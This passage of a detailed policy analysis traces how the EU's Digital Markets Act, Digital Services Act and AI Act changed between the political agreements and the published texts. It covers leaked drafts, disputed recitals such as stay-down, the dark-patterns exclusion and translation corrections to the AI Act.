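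The access terms are the clearest case. The Commission had proposed that gatekeepers give businesses fair and non-discriminatory access to their app stores. The Council also limited the rule to app stores, while Parliament wanted it for every service that the DMA covers. The draft agreement applies it to app stores, search engines and social networks. The last two fall between the Council's and Parliament's mandates, but would look unexplained to someone who knew only the Commission's proposal. The draft also requires gatekeepers to publish their conditions, together with a procedure for settling disputes, and requires the Commission to assess them. Neither mandate included these requirements. The published law keeps all of this in Article 6(12). Its meaning was not obvious even to people who followed the law closely. In May 2022 Riley (2022) asked a mailing list on interoperability what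 such conditions would mean in practice, and asked again five days later, when the final text was available.

Euractiv reported new wording on sideloading that lets outside apps and app stores ask users to make them the default, and an addition from the Council that lets gatekeepers apply "duly justified" security measures. Both mandates already contained that phrase, so the negotiators had no disagreement to settle there. The wording on defaults changed more. Parliament had wanted gatekeepers to ask users, where relevant, whether they wanted a downloaded app as their default. The draft agreement only requires gatekeepers not to prevent the app from asking, and to make the switch easy.

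According to Wolters Kluwer's *Gatekeepers Submit their DMA Compliance Reports*, Google's parent company, Alphabet, maintained until its 2026 report that Android had complied with the rule before the DMA existed, because users could already sideload apps and those apps could already prompt them. Alphabet would have found that harder to argue under Parliament's wording. The draft also adds a restriction found in neither mandate. Gatekeepers may offer users extra security settings against outside apps, but these must be "settings other than default settings", so users have to switch them on.

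The change that Euractiv called entirely new bars a gatekeeper from using the personal data of people who are using another company's service that runs on the gatekeeper's platform. According to the preamble, this should stop Google and Facebook from tracking people across the websites in their advertising networks if those people have refused consent. Gatekeepers may ask for consent only once a year. The aim was already present in Parliament's mandate, which had a related rule against combining personal data for targeted advertising without consent.

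The preamble also gained a general explanation of "contestability" and "fairness", the law's two aims. PYMNTS reports that the changes were meant to make legal challenges harder. Companies that contest a duty in court often argue that it goes beyond the law's purpose, and a broad statement of purpose in the preamble weakens that argument without adding any duty.

For two of the rules, the announcement, the April text and the published article compare as follows.

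| | Default settings | Messaging |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament's announcement, 24 March | Users can freely choose their browser, virtual assistant or search engine | The largest messaging services must open up to smaller ones on request, so that users can exchange messages, send files or make video calls |
| Leaked text, 8 April | Article 6(1)(b): users can easily change defaults, and on first use the gatekeeper must offer them a list of the main browsers, assistants or search engines | Article 6a: messages and files between two people first, group chats within two years, voice and video calls within four |
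| Published law, October | Article 6(3): the same duty | Article 7: the same duty and the same stages |

The final rule on defaults matches what the negotiators announced. Parliament's mandate would have gone further and given users a choice for every pre-installed service the DMA covers, while the Council had asked only that users be able to change their defaults.

The messaging rule also matches its announcement, except for the waiting time. The Commission designated WhatsApp and Messenger as gatekeeper services in September 2023, so their owner, Meta, has until September 2027 to make calls work with other apps. Apple's iMessage, which Parliament had named as an example, never came under the duty because the Commission decided in 2024 not to designate it, not because of the drafting. Parliament had also wanted social networks to connect with each other, but it announced that the negotiators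 had postponed this to a later review.

After April the lawyer-linguists made the usual corrections. They renumbered the articles, fixed "within two year" and corrected a reference in the messaging article that pointed to the wrong paragraph. The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022), the text the legislators were to sign, is dated 11 July, six days after Parliament approved the law by 588 votes to 11.

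### The Digital Services Act after the deal

Negotiators reached a political deal on the DSA in the early hours of 23 April, after 16 hours of talks. IEU Monitoring (2022) reprints the announcements by Parliament, the Council and the Commission. Parliament acknowledged in its release that staff still had to finalise the text "at technical level", and the digital rights group EFF (2022) warned that the final version might not appear for days or weeks.

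According to eco's *Highlights from the Past Week*, a newsletter from the German internet industry association, the consolidated text of the Digital Services Act became public on 10 June 2022, after weeks of bilateral talks between the French presidency and Parliament's rapporteur, the Danish Social Democrat Christel Schaldemose. That was seven weeks after the political deal of 23 April. Some organisations had access to a text earlier. By 9 May the anti-piracy alliance AAPA (2022) had published comments on a four-column document dated 25 April, although a week later the law firm Taylor Wessing (2022) told its clients that the agreed text had not been published.

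In May, members of two other political groups, the liberal Renew group and the Greens, found wording that they did not recognise, as eco's *Highlights from the Past Week* reported. A recital appeared to require platforms to keep illegal content from reappearing after its removal, known as "stay-down". Another passage referred to a 24-hour deadline for removing illegal content in the EU's code of conduct on hate speech, although Parliament had opposed such a deadline. The Greens also said that the text did not reflect the agreed ban on targeting advertisements with sensitive data.

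The longest argument was about stay-down. National governments wanted the recital to explain that once a court has ordered a platform to remove something, the platform should also remove identical material without a new order. Supporters said this only reflected existing case law, and the EU's Court of Justice had ruled in 2019, in a case against Facebook, that a court may order a host to remove identical posts. Opponents replied that a platform can find identical copies only by checking everything its users upload, which would be the "general monitoring" that EU law forbids. Agence Europe's *DSA* (2022) reported a protest letter from technology associations on 24 May, and a letter published by eco objected that negotiators had already rejected the idea, even in trilogue. By then five groups in Parliament, from the Left to the conservative ECR but not including Schaldemose's own, had opposed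 changes to the preamble that nobody had agreed to, according to Digital Watch's *Digital Services Act (DSA) caught in a fight*.

France gave way on 10 June. MLex's *Online platforms to see EU's Digital Services Act wrangling end* (2022) reported that it dropped the stay-down change, but that the two sides kept another disputed recital, on the right of national regulators to block illegal gambling sites run from another EU country. The ambassadors approved the text on 15 June, and Parliament's internal market committee approved it the next day. Table.Media's *DSA* (2022) cites sources close to the negotiations who blamed the imprecision on haste, since France had wanted a deal before its presidential election on 24 April.

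Opposing MEPs outside the bilateral talks read the draft recital in time and had enough votes to threaten the whole law. Otherwise, the recital, which was not legally binding, would have passed easily as a clarification.

### New numbers and new duties

The first full text the Council released is the Coreper letter of 15 June, *Lettre à la présidente de la Commission IMCO du Parlement Européen* (Council of the EU, 2022). Parliament adopted the agreement on 5 July by 539 votes to 54, and the *Official Journal* published the law on 27 October. Four of the announced rules developed as follows.

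| Rule | Announced on 23 April | June text, adopted in July | Published in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative design | A ban, with Parliament giving examples | Article 23a: a ban with an exclusion; the examples become topics for guidance | Article 25: the same |
| Targeted advertising to minors | "Fully banning" it, in Parliament's words | Article 24b: a ban where the platform knows with reasonable certainty that the user is a minor | Article 28: the same |
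| Advertising based on sensitive data | Banned | Article 24(3): banned if it relies on profiling | Article 26(3): the same |
| Crisis measures | Limited to three months | Article 27a | Article 36: three months, with a possible extension |

Almost all the visible differences between the July and October texts of the Digital Services Act are in the numbering. *Digital Services Act*, a table Julian Jaursch compiled for the Berlin think tank interface in September 2022, matches each old number to the new one. Article 23a became Article 25, and Article 27a became Article 36. The lawyer-linguists also divided several long recitals and removed Article 33a, moving its content on search engines into Article 33 and the rest of the section.

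The duties had changed earlier. The June text already limits the ban on advertising to minors to cases where the platform is "aware with reasonable certainty" of the user's age, and under a further paragraph platforms do not have to collect extra data to find out. The Council's announcement had included a hint of this condition, while Parliament's had not. But the Greens got the rule on sensitive data back into a binding article.

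A note in the June text marks the ban on manipulative design as "previously under article 13", in the part of the law that contains duties for all intermediary services, including hosting companies and internet providers. The June text places the ban among the duties of online platforms, in a section that exempts micro and small firms, so fewer companies have to obey it. Parliament's announcement already referred to "online platforms and marketplaces", so the negotiators had probably agreed to the narrower scope by 23 April.

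### Search engines

The Commission's 2020 proposal for the Digital Services Act did not give search engines a regime of their own. By October 2021, the Slovenian presidency's draft in the Council confirmed that they were intermediary services, as Agence Europe reported in *DSA, EU Council Presidency clarifies position on exemption from liability*. In its November mandate, the Council openly extended the duties of very large platforms to very large search engines.

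The negotiators then had to decide how far search engines are liable for illegal pages in their results. The law conditionally exempts three kinds of service from liability: mere conduits such as internet providers, caching services that store copies temporarily, and hosts. In February 2022 the record companies' association IFPI (2022) lobbied against an amendment that would treat search engines as caching services. It argued that the amendment was technically wrong and would make it harder to get search engines to demote pirate sites, remove links or stop autocomplete suggestions that lead to them. It asked the negotiators to return to the Commission's proposal or, failing that, to impose duties on search engines without exempting them from liability.

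Rights holders tried again at the end of the negotiations. Digitale Gesellschaft's *Ausnahmezustand im Digital Services Act* (2022), which the German digital rights group published on the eve of the last trilogue, described a last-minute push for broad monitoring duties for search engines. The push failed, and after the deal the ECR group said its negotiator, Adam Bielan, had fended off a proposal that would have led to the mass deletion of websites from search engines.

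The announcements of 23 April mention only the rules for the largest search engines. Those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce the risks they create, and they face fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. The published law leaves search engines' liability open. It defines a search engine as an intermediary service, and a recital lists search engines among the services that may benefit from the liability exemptions. Whether a particular service is a conduit, a cache or a host depends on how it works technically, case by case. Neither the record companies nor the search engines got the rule they wanted, and the courts will have to settle the question of liability.

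### The crisis response mechanism

The crisis mechanism appeared in neither negotiating mandate. The Commission's proposal had provided only for voluntary crisis protocols, which survive as Article 48. On 22 March 2022, a month into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and with trilogues under way since January, the Commission presented the member states with a crisis management mechanism and a supervisory fee for very large platforms (Bertuzzi 2022, *DSA*, Euractiv). DSA Observatory's *The DSA's crisis approach* names the invasion and the Commission's wish to require extra measures from very large platforms in a crisis as the triggers. The EU had already banned the Russian broadcasters Russia Today and Sputnik and required platforms to remove their content.

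In *EU on cusp of deal to force tech giants to tackle disinformation* (2022), the Centre for European Reform, a think tank, summarised the Commission's argument that it must be able to direct how platforms respond to events like the invasion. Zach Meyers of the same think tank objected that the Commission also wanted to decide for itself whether there was a crisis.

EDRi's *Public Statement on New Crisis Response Mechanism* (12 April 2022) criticised the new Article 27a and its introduction through closed trilogues. In EDRi's *A new crisis response mechanism for the DSA*, 38 organisations told the negotiators to stop negotiating outside their mandates. The DSA Human Rights Alliance (2022) complained that the Commission could declare a crisis unilaterally and demand undefined measures, with no clear definition of a crisis and no fixed end date. Other critics feared that emergency measures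 could last for years.

The deal answered some of these objections. According to the Council's announcement, the Commission may act only on the recommendation of the board of national regulators. According to Parliament's announcement, the measures are limited to three months. The published Article 36 also defines a crisis as extraordinary circumstances that lead to a serious threat to public security or public health in the EU or a significant part of it, and it leaves the choice of specific measures to the company. But it also lets the Commission, on the board's recommendation, extend the period by up to three months, for a maximum of six. Parliament's announcement did not mention the extension.

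The article had been public in some form for weeks by then, and it changed most in the ten days before the deal. After the deal, Access Now's *EU's Political Deal On The Digital Services Act* still called its inclusion "brash". Access Now would have had a stronger case against the procedure than against the final text, because no committee in Parliament had debated the mechanism before the negotiators took it up, and the committee could later only accept or reject it along with the rest of the deal.

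EDRi's statement had also opposed a proposed Article 25a, which would have let national regulators treat smaller platforms as very large ones and so extend the risk duties to them. Jaursch's list of the July articles does not include Article 25a. The supervisory fee remained, as Article 43.

### Manipulative design and Article 25(2)

"Dark patterns" are designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a large green "accept" button beside a tiny "refuse" link. The Commission's proposal did not ban them. Parliament's mandate of January 2022 banned them for all intermediary services and listed practices that providers had to avoid, several of which concerned consent to the use of personal data. The Council's mandate banned them only on online marketplaces.

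During the DMA negotiations, France firmly promised Parliament a solution on dark patterns in the DSA, according to Table.Media's *Not child's play* (2022). On 22 April, the day of the last trilogue, Agence Europe's *European Parliament/EU Council negotiations on eu rules for digital services prove arduous* still listed the issue as unresolved.

The next morning both institutions announced a ban. Parliament's release said that platforms should not give more prominence to a particular choice or urge people to change their choice through pop-ups, and that cancelling a subscription should become as easy as taking one out. Neither release mentioned an exclusion, but the text of 15 June contains one. Under the second paragraph of Article 23a, now Article 25(2), the ban "shall not apply to practices covered by" the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (the EU's main law against misleading consumers)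 or the GDPR. The third paragraph lists Parliament's examples as practices on which the Commission "may issue guidance".

The exclusion therefore entered the public text between the announcement and June. Staff may have added it after the deal, but the clause was still open on 22 April, so the negotiators may instead have traded the exclusion for the wider ban that night and left it out of their press releases. The June text does not settle this because it marks changes only against the Commission's 2020 proposal, and it does not show who asked for the clause. Comparing the four-column document of 25 April with the last table before the trilogue would date the exclusion more closely.

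The exclusion narrowed the ban that Parliament had announced. A cookie banner that hides the "refuse" button concerns consent under the GDPR, and a subscription that is hard to cancel is usually a matter for consumer law. Most of Parliament's examples can therefore fall outside the article that was supposed to ban them.

There are reasonable arguments for such a clause. The practices remain illegal under the older laws, whose authorities have years of experience with them, and a company does not face two regulators applying different tests to the same design. *Regulating Dark Patterns* (2023) describes the directive as often the more specific law for consumers, and lawyers commonly give the more specific law priority. But the clause excludes practices that the other laws "cover", which is a wider category than the practices they forbid. Taken literally, it would also exempt from the DSA a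 design that consumer law examines and allows.

Opinions differ on how much the ban adds to existing law. The law firm Osborne Clarke expected it to have less practical effect than people might assume. Citing an EU report, the firm named infinite scroll and autoplay as the only known dark patterns that neither law definitely covers. It also pointed to designs aimed at businesses, since consumer law does not protect businesses. DSA Observatory (2026) argues that the ban is also limited because it concerns individual decisions and does not cover the commercial model that rewards keeping people online. Others point out that Article 25 does protect business users, and that fines under the DSA can be higher than under the older laws.

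Complaints about the same marketplace can fall under different laws. If a shopper sees a countdown for an offer that never ends, the complaint belongs to the consumer authorities. If a visitor cannot find the button to refuse tracking, it belongs to the data protection authorities. Of these three examples, only the complaint of a small trader who buys advertising because a misleading screen suggests that it is compulsory falls clearly under Article 25. For the visitor's case, a research note by the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) confirms that if a platform's dark pattern violates the GDPR, the GDPR determines whether it is legal. The Commission has acknowledged that the unclear boundary with consumer law makes enforcement harder.

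Cases up to 2026 follow this division fairly closely. In June 2025 the European consumer organisation BEUC and 25 of its allies complained to the Commission and national authorities that the fashion retailer Shein was using fake scarcity messages and nagging notifications, according to the Digital Fairness Act newsletter's *European Consumer Summit 2025*. Consumer law covers messages that push shoppers to buy, so Article 25 offers little against them.

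The Commission has used Article 25 where nobody was selling anything to the person deceived or asking for their data. In October 2025 it provisionally found that Facebook and Instagram used dark patterns in their forms for reporting illegal content. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA, partly because the paid blue checkmark misled users about whether X had verified an account. In February 2026 it issued provisional findings on TikTok's infinite scroll and autoplay, which Osborne Clarke had thought might be left for Article 25. For those features it relied on the duty of very large platforms to assess and reduce risks, which has no exclusion like the one in Article 25.

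## The AI Act from handshake to Official Journal, 2023 to 2026

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, reached the *Official Journal* seven months after its negotiators announced a deal, compared with less than five months for the GDPR. Its drafters also had more left to write, because some articles had no agreed wording at the time of the deal, whereas the GDPR's text was nearly complete when its negotiators reached agreement.

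| Date | Step | State of the text |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the law | Starting version |
| 6 December 2022 | Governments adopt their general approach | Council's mandate |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position; first trilogue | Parliament's mandate |
| 6 to 8 December 2023 | Fifth and last trilogue | Political agreement, with some articles unwritten |
| 22 December 2023 | Officials have a full text | Not public |
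| 21 January 2024 | Governments receive the consolidated draft | Leaked the next day |
| 2 February 2024 | Coreper endorses the compromise | First official publication follows |
| 13 March 2024 | Parliament votes | Before legal revision and translation |
| 24 April 2024 | Parliament approves a corrigendum | Revised text replaces the one MEPs voted on |
| 21 May 2024 | The Council adopts the law | Final |
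| 12 July 2024 | Publication | 24 language versions |
| 1 August 2024 | Entry into force | |
| 9 October 2025 | Corrections in the *Official Journal* | Several language versions change |

### What the negotiators had in writing

The first four trilogues, between June and October 2023, settled the less controversial parts of the law. These included the measures to support innovation and the method for classifying an AI system as high-risk, according to a January 2024 note from the Council of the European Union's presidency to the ambassadors. Most of the Act's duties concern high-risk systems, which are used in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit or policing. Four large subjects remained open: general-purpose AI models, supervision, prohibited uses and the police. The ambassadors gave Spain, which then held the presidency, a revised mandate on 29 November and 1 December, days before the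 last trilogue began.

Staff had drafted much of the text by then. A Council of the EU document from October 2023 lists the articles they had prepared for the politicians to confirm. These included the requirements on risk management, data and documentation for high-risk systems (Articles 8 to 12) and the final part of the law, which sets fines and dates (Articles 70 to 85). The list left out Articles 54a and 54b, on testing high-risk systems in real conditions.

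The last trilogue took about 36 hours over three days, including a 22-hour session. Hendrix (2023), in *Europe Advances Its AI Act*, interviewed the journalist Luca Bertuzzi, then technology editor of the news site Euractiv, on the day after the deal. Bertuzzi had seen a couple of working texts, but said some articles still had no agreed text. He expected a consolidated version in January at the earliest. He warned that officials would have to work out many details at technical level, and that political points could change in the process.

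Some of the people Bertuzzi asked about the deal were too exhausted to remember details they had discussed twelve hours earlier. Where the negotiators had written nothing down, their memories were the main record of what they had agreed, so either side could claim in good faith that its own draft reflected it.

Early reports are also an unreliable baseline for the numbers. Bertuzzi gave the highest fine as 6.5 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover and stressed that the figure was provisional. The published law sets it at 7 per cent. The increase probably came from the trilogue itself rather than from staff after the deal, since 6.5 per cent was the limit in the Council's revised mandate and the institutions' own announcements of 9 December already gave 7 per cent.

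### Eleven meetings and a change of presidency

Staff resumed work on 12 December at the first of eleven planned technical meetings, IAPP reported. Mukherjee and Foo of Reuters had learned from people familiar with the plans that government officials and MEPs' aides would settle the law's scope and how it would work. They would also discuss the legal basis for governments' use of biometric surveillance, copyright issues raised by large AI models, and how to regulate systems such as ChatGPT.

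Politicians had argued over these subjects in the last trilogue, so the remaining work went well beyond punctuation and cross-references. This does not prove that staff reopened the subjects, since a technical meeting on biometric surveillance may only put an agreed answer into legal language.

Before the winter holiday, the deputy ambassadors of France, Germany and Italy declined to endorse the agreement because they had not seen the final text, according to Cunningham's article for the law firm Bird & Bird, *Technical efforts underway to push AI Act across the finish line*. All three governments also had reservations about the compromise.

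By 22 December, two weeks after the deal, officials had a full text. On 1 January 2024 Belgium took over the Council presidency from Spain, so the government that had negotiated the final compromises no longer represented the Council when the drafters finished the wording. Parliament's negotiators stayed the same. Belgium scheduled technical meetings in January and aimed for a consolidated text by the end of the month. Early February was the latest realistic date, because Parliament and the Council both had to adopt the law before the European elections in June.

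### The leaks of 22 January

The Belgian presidency sent the governments the draft on the afternoon of Sunday 21 January. The Austrian law firm Schoenherr passed on a copy, *AI-Act Draft* (2024), with the heading "Final draft as updated on 21/01" and the time 17:11.

Bertuzzi published the document the next day. It had 892 pages in four columns and showed where a clause came from. He called his decision "rather unprecedented" and justified it by the "massive public attention" to the law, IAPP reported. Shortly afterwards Laura Caroli, a senior adviser in the European Parliament, shared a 258-page consolidated version, which contained only the agreed text and was easier to read as a law.

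The governments' experts were due to discuss the draft in the Council's telecommunications working party on 24 January, three days after it arrived. The ambassadors were to decide on 2 February. Bertuzzi reported that national delegates would not have time to analyse the whole text and would have to concentrate on the key articles.

A Council official disagreed, telling the technology news site Tech Monitor that two weeks was an "exceptionally long" time for governments to read a text before Coreper, and that all parties had agreed to this plan in December. The period was twelve days, but that was still longer than for the GDPR, which Coreper confirmed three days after the deal, or the DSA, which it approved five days after the consolidated text became public.

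The GDPR comparison is less favourable than it looks, because governments had been able to read a full consolidated text of that law before the final trilogue and needed to check only the last changes. In January 2024 they were reading some articles of the AI Act for the first time in final form. Kirsten Rulf, who had negotiated the Act for the German chancellery, told Tech Monitor that the schedule was incredibly tight, especially for countries like Germany that follow the *Ressortprinzip*. Each minister there runs their own department independently, so several ministries had to examine the text.

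The leaks let everyone else read the compromise eleven days early, because the institutions published it only after the Coreper vote, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The presidency's explanatory note of 26 January was a restricted document. Without the leaks, companies, campaigners and most MEPs would have had to rely on press releases until the ambassadors voted.

Readers of the leaked text soon found details that the announcements had not made clear. Joe Jones of IAPP reported that obligations for high-risk systems would start 36 months after the law's entry into force, instead of the general 24. IAPP thought the longer period had gone unnoticed in December. This first reading found a real delay but overstated it. According to the presidency's note, the 36 months applied only to systems covered by Annex II, meaning AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as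 machinery or medical devices. High-risk systems in areas such as hiring or credit had 24 months.

The 892-page table had the same limits as the leaked DMA table of 2022. Outsiders could use it to find phrases that neither mandate contained, but could not tell whether negotiators had added them in the trilogue or staff had added them in the following six weeks. To tell, they would also need the text of 22 December or the working texts of the trilogue.

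Companies and their lawyers used the leaked versions to prepare. White & Case's *The pre-final text of the EU’s AI Act leaked online* is one of many client alerts based on them. The leaked versions also let campaigners object to specific wording. But the leaks apparently changed little in the text. In the DSA talks, MEPs who read a disputed recital in time forced the French presidency to drop it. Nothing similar followed the January leaks, and a source told Agence Europe after the Coreper vote that there had been few last-minute changes.

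### What happened to the text in January

In its note to the ambassadors, the presidency wrote that the Council and Parliament had agreed on all political issues and had then carried out further technical work in January to "align the text of the recitals with the text of the articles". By this account, the negotiators had settled the articles in the last trilogue, and only the recitals still needed adjusting.

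Others described more than that. Bertuzzi had said on 9 December that some articles lacked agreed wording, so somebody must have written it later. The Reuters report had listed scope, surveillance and copyright as subjects for the technical meetings. A Council official told Tech Monitor that the leaked text was an unofficial version, compiled from technical discussions between Council and Parliament experts. German MEPs complained that last-minute revisions had opened loopholes that let police use facial recognition on recorded footage without a judge's consent.

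The dates resolve part of the conflict. The presidency's statement covers January. Staff may have written the missing articles between 12 and 22 December and then spent January mainly on the recitals. If so, the statement is accurate but leaves out the two weeks that mattered most. The German MEPs' complaint is harder to reconcile with the statement, because it concerns what the police may do, which has to be settled in an article.

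The rest of the note does not help to date the changes, because the presidency measured nearly all of them against the Council's mandate. It told the ambassadors that the exclusion for national security had been "fine tuned" to match other recent laws, that the ban on predicting individual crimes had been "slightly modified", and that two decisions on general-purpose models would need a different type of Commission act because the one in the mandate was legally impossible. The ambassadors could see how far the result differed from their instructions, but not which differences Spain had accepted in the trilogue and which the drafters had introduced afterwards.

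Work on recitals can also change the substance of the law. Providers of general-purpose models must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they used for training. According to the note, Recital 60k says the summary should be comprehensive at a general level rather than technically detailed, and should take account of trade secrets. An author who wants to know whether a company used their books will care about that sentence at least as much as about the article. If the drafters wrote it in January, they chose one of the article's possible meanings when they aligned the recital with it.

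### The Coreper vote and the declaration

The remaining risk for the law was a blocking minority in the Council. At least four countries with more than 35 per cent of the EU's population can stop a law. France, Germany and Italy together have nearly half the population, so they needed only one more country. On 22 January Bertuzzi reported that France was still considering forming a blocking minority to get concessions into the text. Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European New School of Digital Studies, told Tech Monitor that he thought a blocking minority was unlikely, because Germany would have had to spend a lot of political capital.

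Germany gave way on 30 January, when its digital minister, Volker Wissing, announced that the government would support the agreement. His party, the liberal FDP, had dropped its objections. On 2 February the ambassadors of all 27 countries approved the text. France agreed after obtaining regular updates of the threshold above which a model counts as a systemic risk, and a mention of business secrecy in a recital on copyright. "We have been heard," its economy ministry said, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*.

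Open Future's *Compromise text approved by the Member States* (2024), a short notice from a think tank that campaigns for open access to knowledge, described the same result as a French retreat on the two remaining points. France had considered the copyright rule too broad and the threshold too low. These accounts are compatible, because France did not get a narrower rule or a higher threshold but could point to wording that might soften both.

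That wording was not new on the day of the vote. The presidency's note of 26 January already mentioned both the Commission's duty to adapt the threshold and the protection of trade secrets. France may have won these passages earlier in January, or they may have been in the text all along and served only as its reason for changing position. The Irish music rights organisation IMRO told its members that negotiations on the definitive text had continued until the week before the vote. IMRO belonged to the camp that had lobbied against the French demands, and it may have meant France's threats rather than redrafting. Even so, its account fits poorly with the idea that only the recitals were still being changed.

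The Commission issued a statement alongside the vote for governments whose wishes did not fit into the text. A source described it to Agence Europe as a way for some countries to have their wishes met again. According to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2024), the governments gave the Commission several additional tasks, and Germany and France in particular had asked it to deal with practical questions promptly. Austria circulated its own statement about data protection.

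A declaration of this kind does not change the wording of the law, so Parliament did not need to agree to it. This makes it useful at the end of a negotiation, when a government wants something to show at home and nobody wants to reopen the text. A comparison of successive drafts will not show the declaration, but it can still affect how the law is applied, because the Commission writes the guidelines that companies and authorities will follow.

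### Parliament's vote and the April corrigendum

On 2 February Agence Europe still expected the full Parliament to vote in early April. It voted on 13 March, less than six weeks after the Coreper letter and before the lawyer-linguists had time to finish the legal revision and translation.

According to Agence Europe's *Latest translated version of ‘AI Act’ approved by MEPs* (2024), the President submitted a corrigendum on 24 April, and because nobody objected, the revised text became Parliament's position. The corrigendum contained the whole revised law, unlike the short lists of errors that correct a law after publication.

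The most visible change was the numbering, so anyone tracing a clause back to the leaked drafts has to match the article numbers first. Between January and publication, the classification of general-purpose models with systemic risk moved from Article 52a to Article 51, the rule for systems already on the market from Article 83 to Article 111, the dates of application from Article 85 to Article 113, and the assessment of effects on fundamental rights from Article 29a to Article 27.

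The revision did not change the main figures. The highest fine is still €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover, and the threshold for systemic risk is 10^25 computing operations used in training. Public authorities that already use high-risk systems still have four years longer than others to comply. The matching figures are consistent with DataGuidance's description of the corrigendum, though they do not prove that every sentence kept its meaning.

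The procedure offered little protection against an unnoticed change of substance. Opponents would have had 24 hours to find one in a renumbered law of well over a hundred articles, and few people were likely to try in the last session before an election.

The remaining steps took longer than planned. In April, Agence Europe expected the Council to adopt the Act within days and expected it to enter into force at the end of May. The Council adopted it on 21 May, and the presidents signed it on 13 June, according to the timetable in European Sources Online. It appeared in the *Official Journal* on 12 July and entered into force on 1 August, according to Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*.

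This two-month delay had a small effect on people's rights, because the deadlines run from entry into force. The bans on certain uses of AI began to apply on 2 February 2025, six months after the Act entered into force. If it had entered into force at the end of May, they would have started around the end of November 2024. The rules for general-purpose models followed on 2 August 2025. The published text set 2 August 2026 as the general date of application and 2 August 2027 as the date for AI in regulated products. Parliament and the Council later postponed the dates for high-risk systems in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, published in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July 2026.

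### The missing "nicht"

Translation errors emerged after publication, as they had with the GDPR. On 17 September 2025 the Council of the EU circulated corrections to nine language versions and gave governments eight days to comment. Further lists followed in December 2025 and in March and April 2026. The following corrections changed, or seemed to change, what the law required.

| Language and provision | Before | After | Difference on paper |
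|---|---|---|---|
| German, Article 3(40) | A system counts as biometric categorisation if it is an ancillary function of another commercial service | If it is *not* such a function | The definition had been reversed |
| German, Article 111(2) | The transitional rule covers "Betreiber" (deployers) | It covers "Akteure" (operators) | Providers and importers benefit too |
| Hungarian, Article 3(49) and others | "Serious unexpected event" | "Serious incident" | A failure need not be unexpected |
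| Dutch, Recital 19 | Online spaces fall within the scope | They do not | A missing "niet" returns |
| Czech, Article 19(1) | Users keep the logs | Providers keep the logs | The duty changes hands |
| Irish, Article 51(2) | 10^25 | The same number with a raised exponent, as far as one can tell | None |

Biometric categorisation means sorting people into groups by their faces, voices or other bodily data. The Act bans systems that do this to infer, for example, someone's race, religion or political opinions, and it treats other biometric categorisation systems as high-risk. The definition leaves out systems that are only a minor, technically necessary part of another commercial service. A typical example is a filter that shows shoppers how a pair of glasses would look on them, which has to analyse their faces to work.

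The German text had lost the word *nicht* (not), so it defined biometric categorisation as covering only such minor functions. Taken literally, the definition covered the glasses filter but not a system that sorted job applicants' photographs by presumed religion. The sentence was grammatical, and its odd result was the only obvious sign of a mistake to a German reader.

*Berichtigung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689 des Europäischen Parlaments und des Rates* (2025), published in the Official Journal of the European Union on 9 October 2025, corrected the German text. By then the ban had applied for eight months and the fines for breaking it for about ten weeks. The practical danger was limited, because a court would have compared the German text with the other language versions, which had the opposite meaning. But a German company contesting a fine could have cited the German wording in its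 defence.

The corrected German sentence is still clumsy. The English version covers any system that sorts people by biometric data "unless it is ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary", so a system falls outside the definition only if it meets both conditions. In German, the restored *nicht* stands before the first condition, and a pedantic reader could apply it to that condition only. A system would then have to be strictly necessary to count as biometric categorisation, which makes no sense.

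The other German correction concerned Article 111(2), which exempts high-risk systems already in use before a certain date unless their design changes significantly. The English text gives this exemption to "operators", a term that includes the companies that make, import and use a system. The German text originally gave it to *Betreiber*, the Act's word for those who use a system. A German manufacturer could have concluded that the exemption did not extend to its duties.

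The Hungarian text's term for a serious incident had included the word for "unexpected". Providers of high-risk systems and of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the authorities. Under the old wording, a provider might have argued that it did not have to report a failure it had foreseen. The Hungarian list of corrections replaced the term in the definition and in the articles that use it. It also removed "serious" from a passage on the reports that authorities write about their sandboxes, which are supervised test environments, so that these reports cover all incidents.

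The Irish correction could not have lowered the compute threshold, because it dealt only with the Irish version and every other language still gives the figure as 10^25. In a plain-text copy of the Council's document, the correction changes "10^25" to "1025", which would lower the threshold from ten million billion billion operations to about a thousand, a level practically every AI model would exceed. The corrected text probably has a raised exponent that is lost when copied as plain text.

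Most of the remaining changes were small. The Spanish text changed its word for a deepfake from *ultrasuplantación* to *ultrafalsificación*. The old word suggested impersonating a person, but the definition also covers objects, places and events. The French text dropped a stray plural. The Spanish correction in the Official Journal, *Corrección de errores del Reglamento (UE) 2024/1689*, has the same document number and date as the German one.

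### Later corrections

On 12 December 2025 the Council of the EU circulated corrections to the Dutch and Slovenian texts of the AI Act and gave governments three days to comment. Recital 19 explains which places count as publicly accessible, which affects the limits on live facial recognition by the police. The Dutch version had included online spaces "because they are not physical spaces", a contradiction readers could spot without looking at another language. The Slovenian corrections changed several terms in the rules on general-purpose models, such as "general usability" where other versions have "generality".

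The Czech error was more consequential. High-risk systems must automatically record what they do, so that investigators can later find out the reason for a decision, such as rejecting an applicant. Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs as far as they control them, but the Czech version placed this duty on "users". Deployers, the organisations that use the systems, have a separate duty to keep logs under Article 26, so the Czech text seemed to impose the duty on them twice and leave providers out. The Czech version defines a different term for deployers, so a careful reader might have suspected a mistake.

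The Council of the EU circulated the Czech correction as a draft on 16 March 2026 and gave governments eight days to comment. Such a correction becomes official only when it is published in the *Official Journal*. Other corrections to the Act took about three weeks to be published. The mistake had not yet harmed anyone, because the duties for high-risk systems did not apply at the time.

A further list of corrections from the Council of the EU, dated 17 April 2026, covered two Dutch paragraphs both numbered 11 and two superfluous letters in a Spanish annex. The Official Journal of the European Union published the Spanish correction on 4 May as *Corrección de errores del Reglamento (UE) 2024/1689* (2026).

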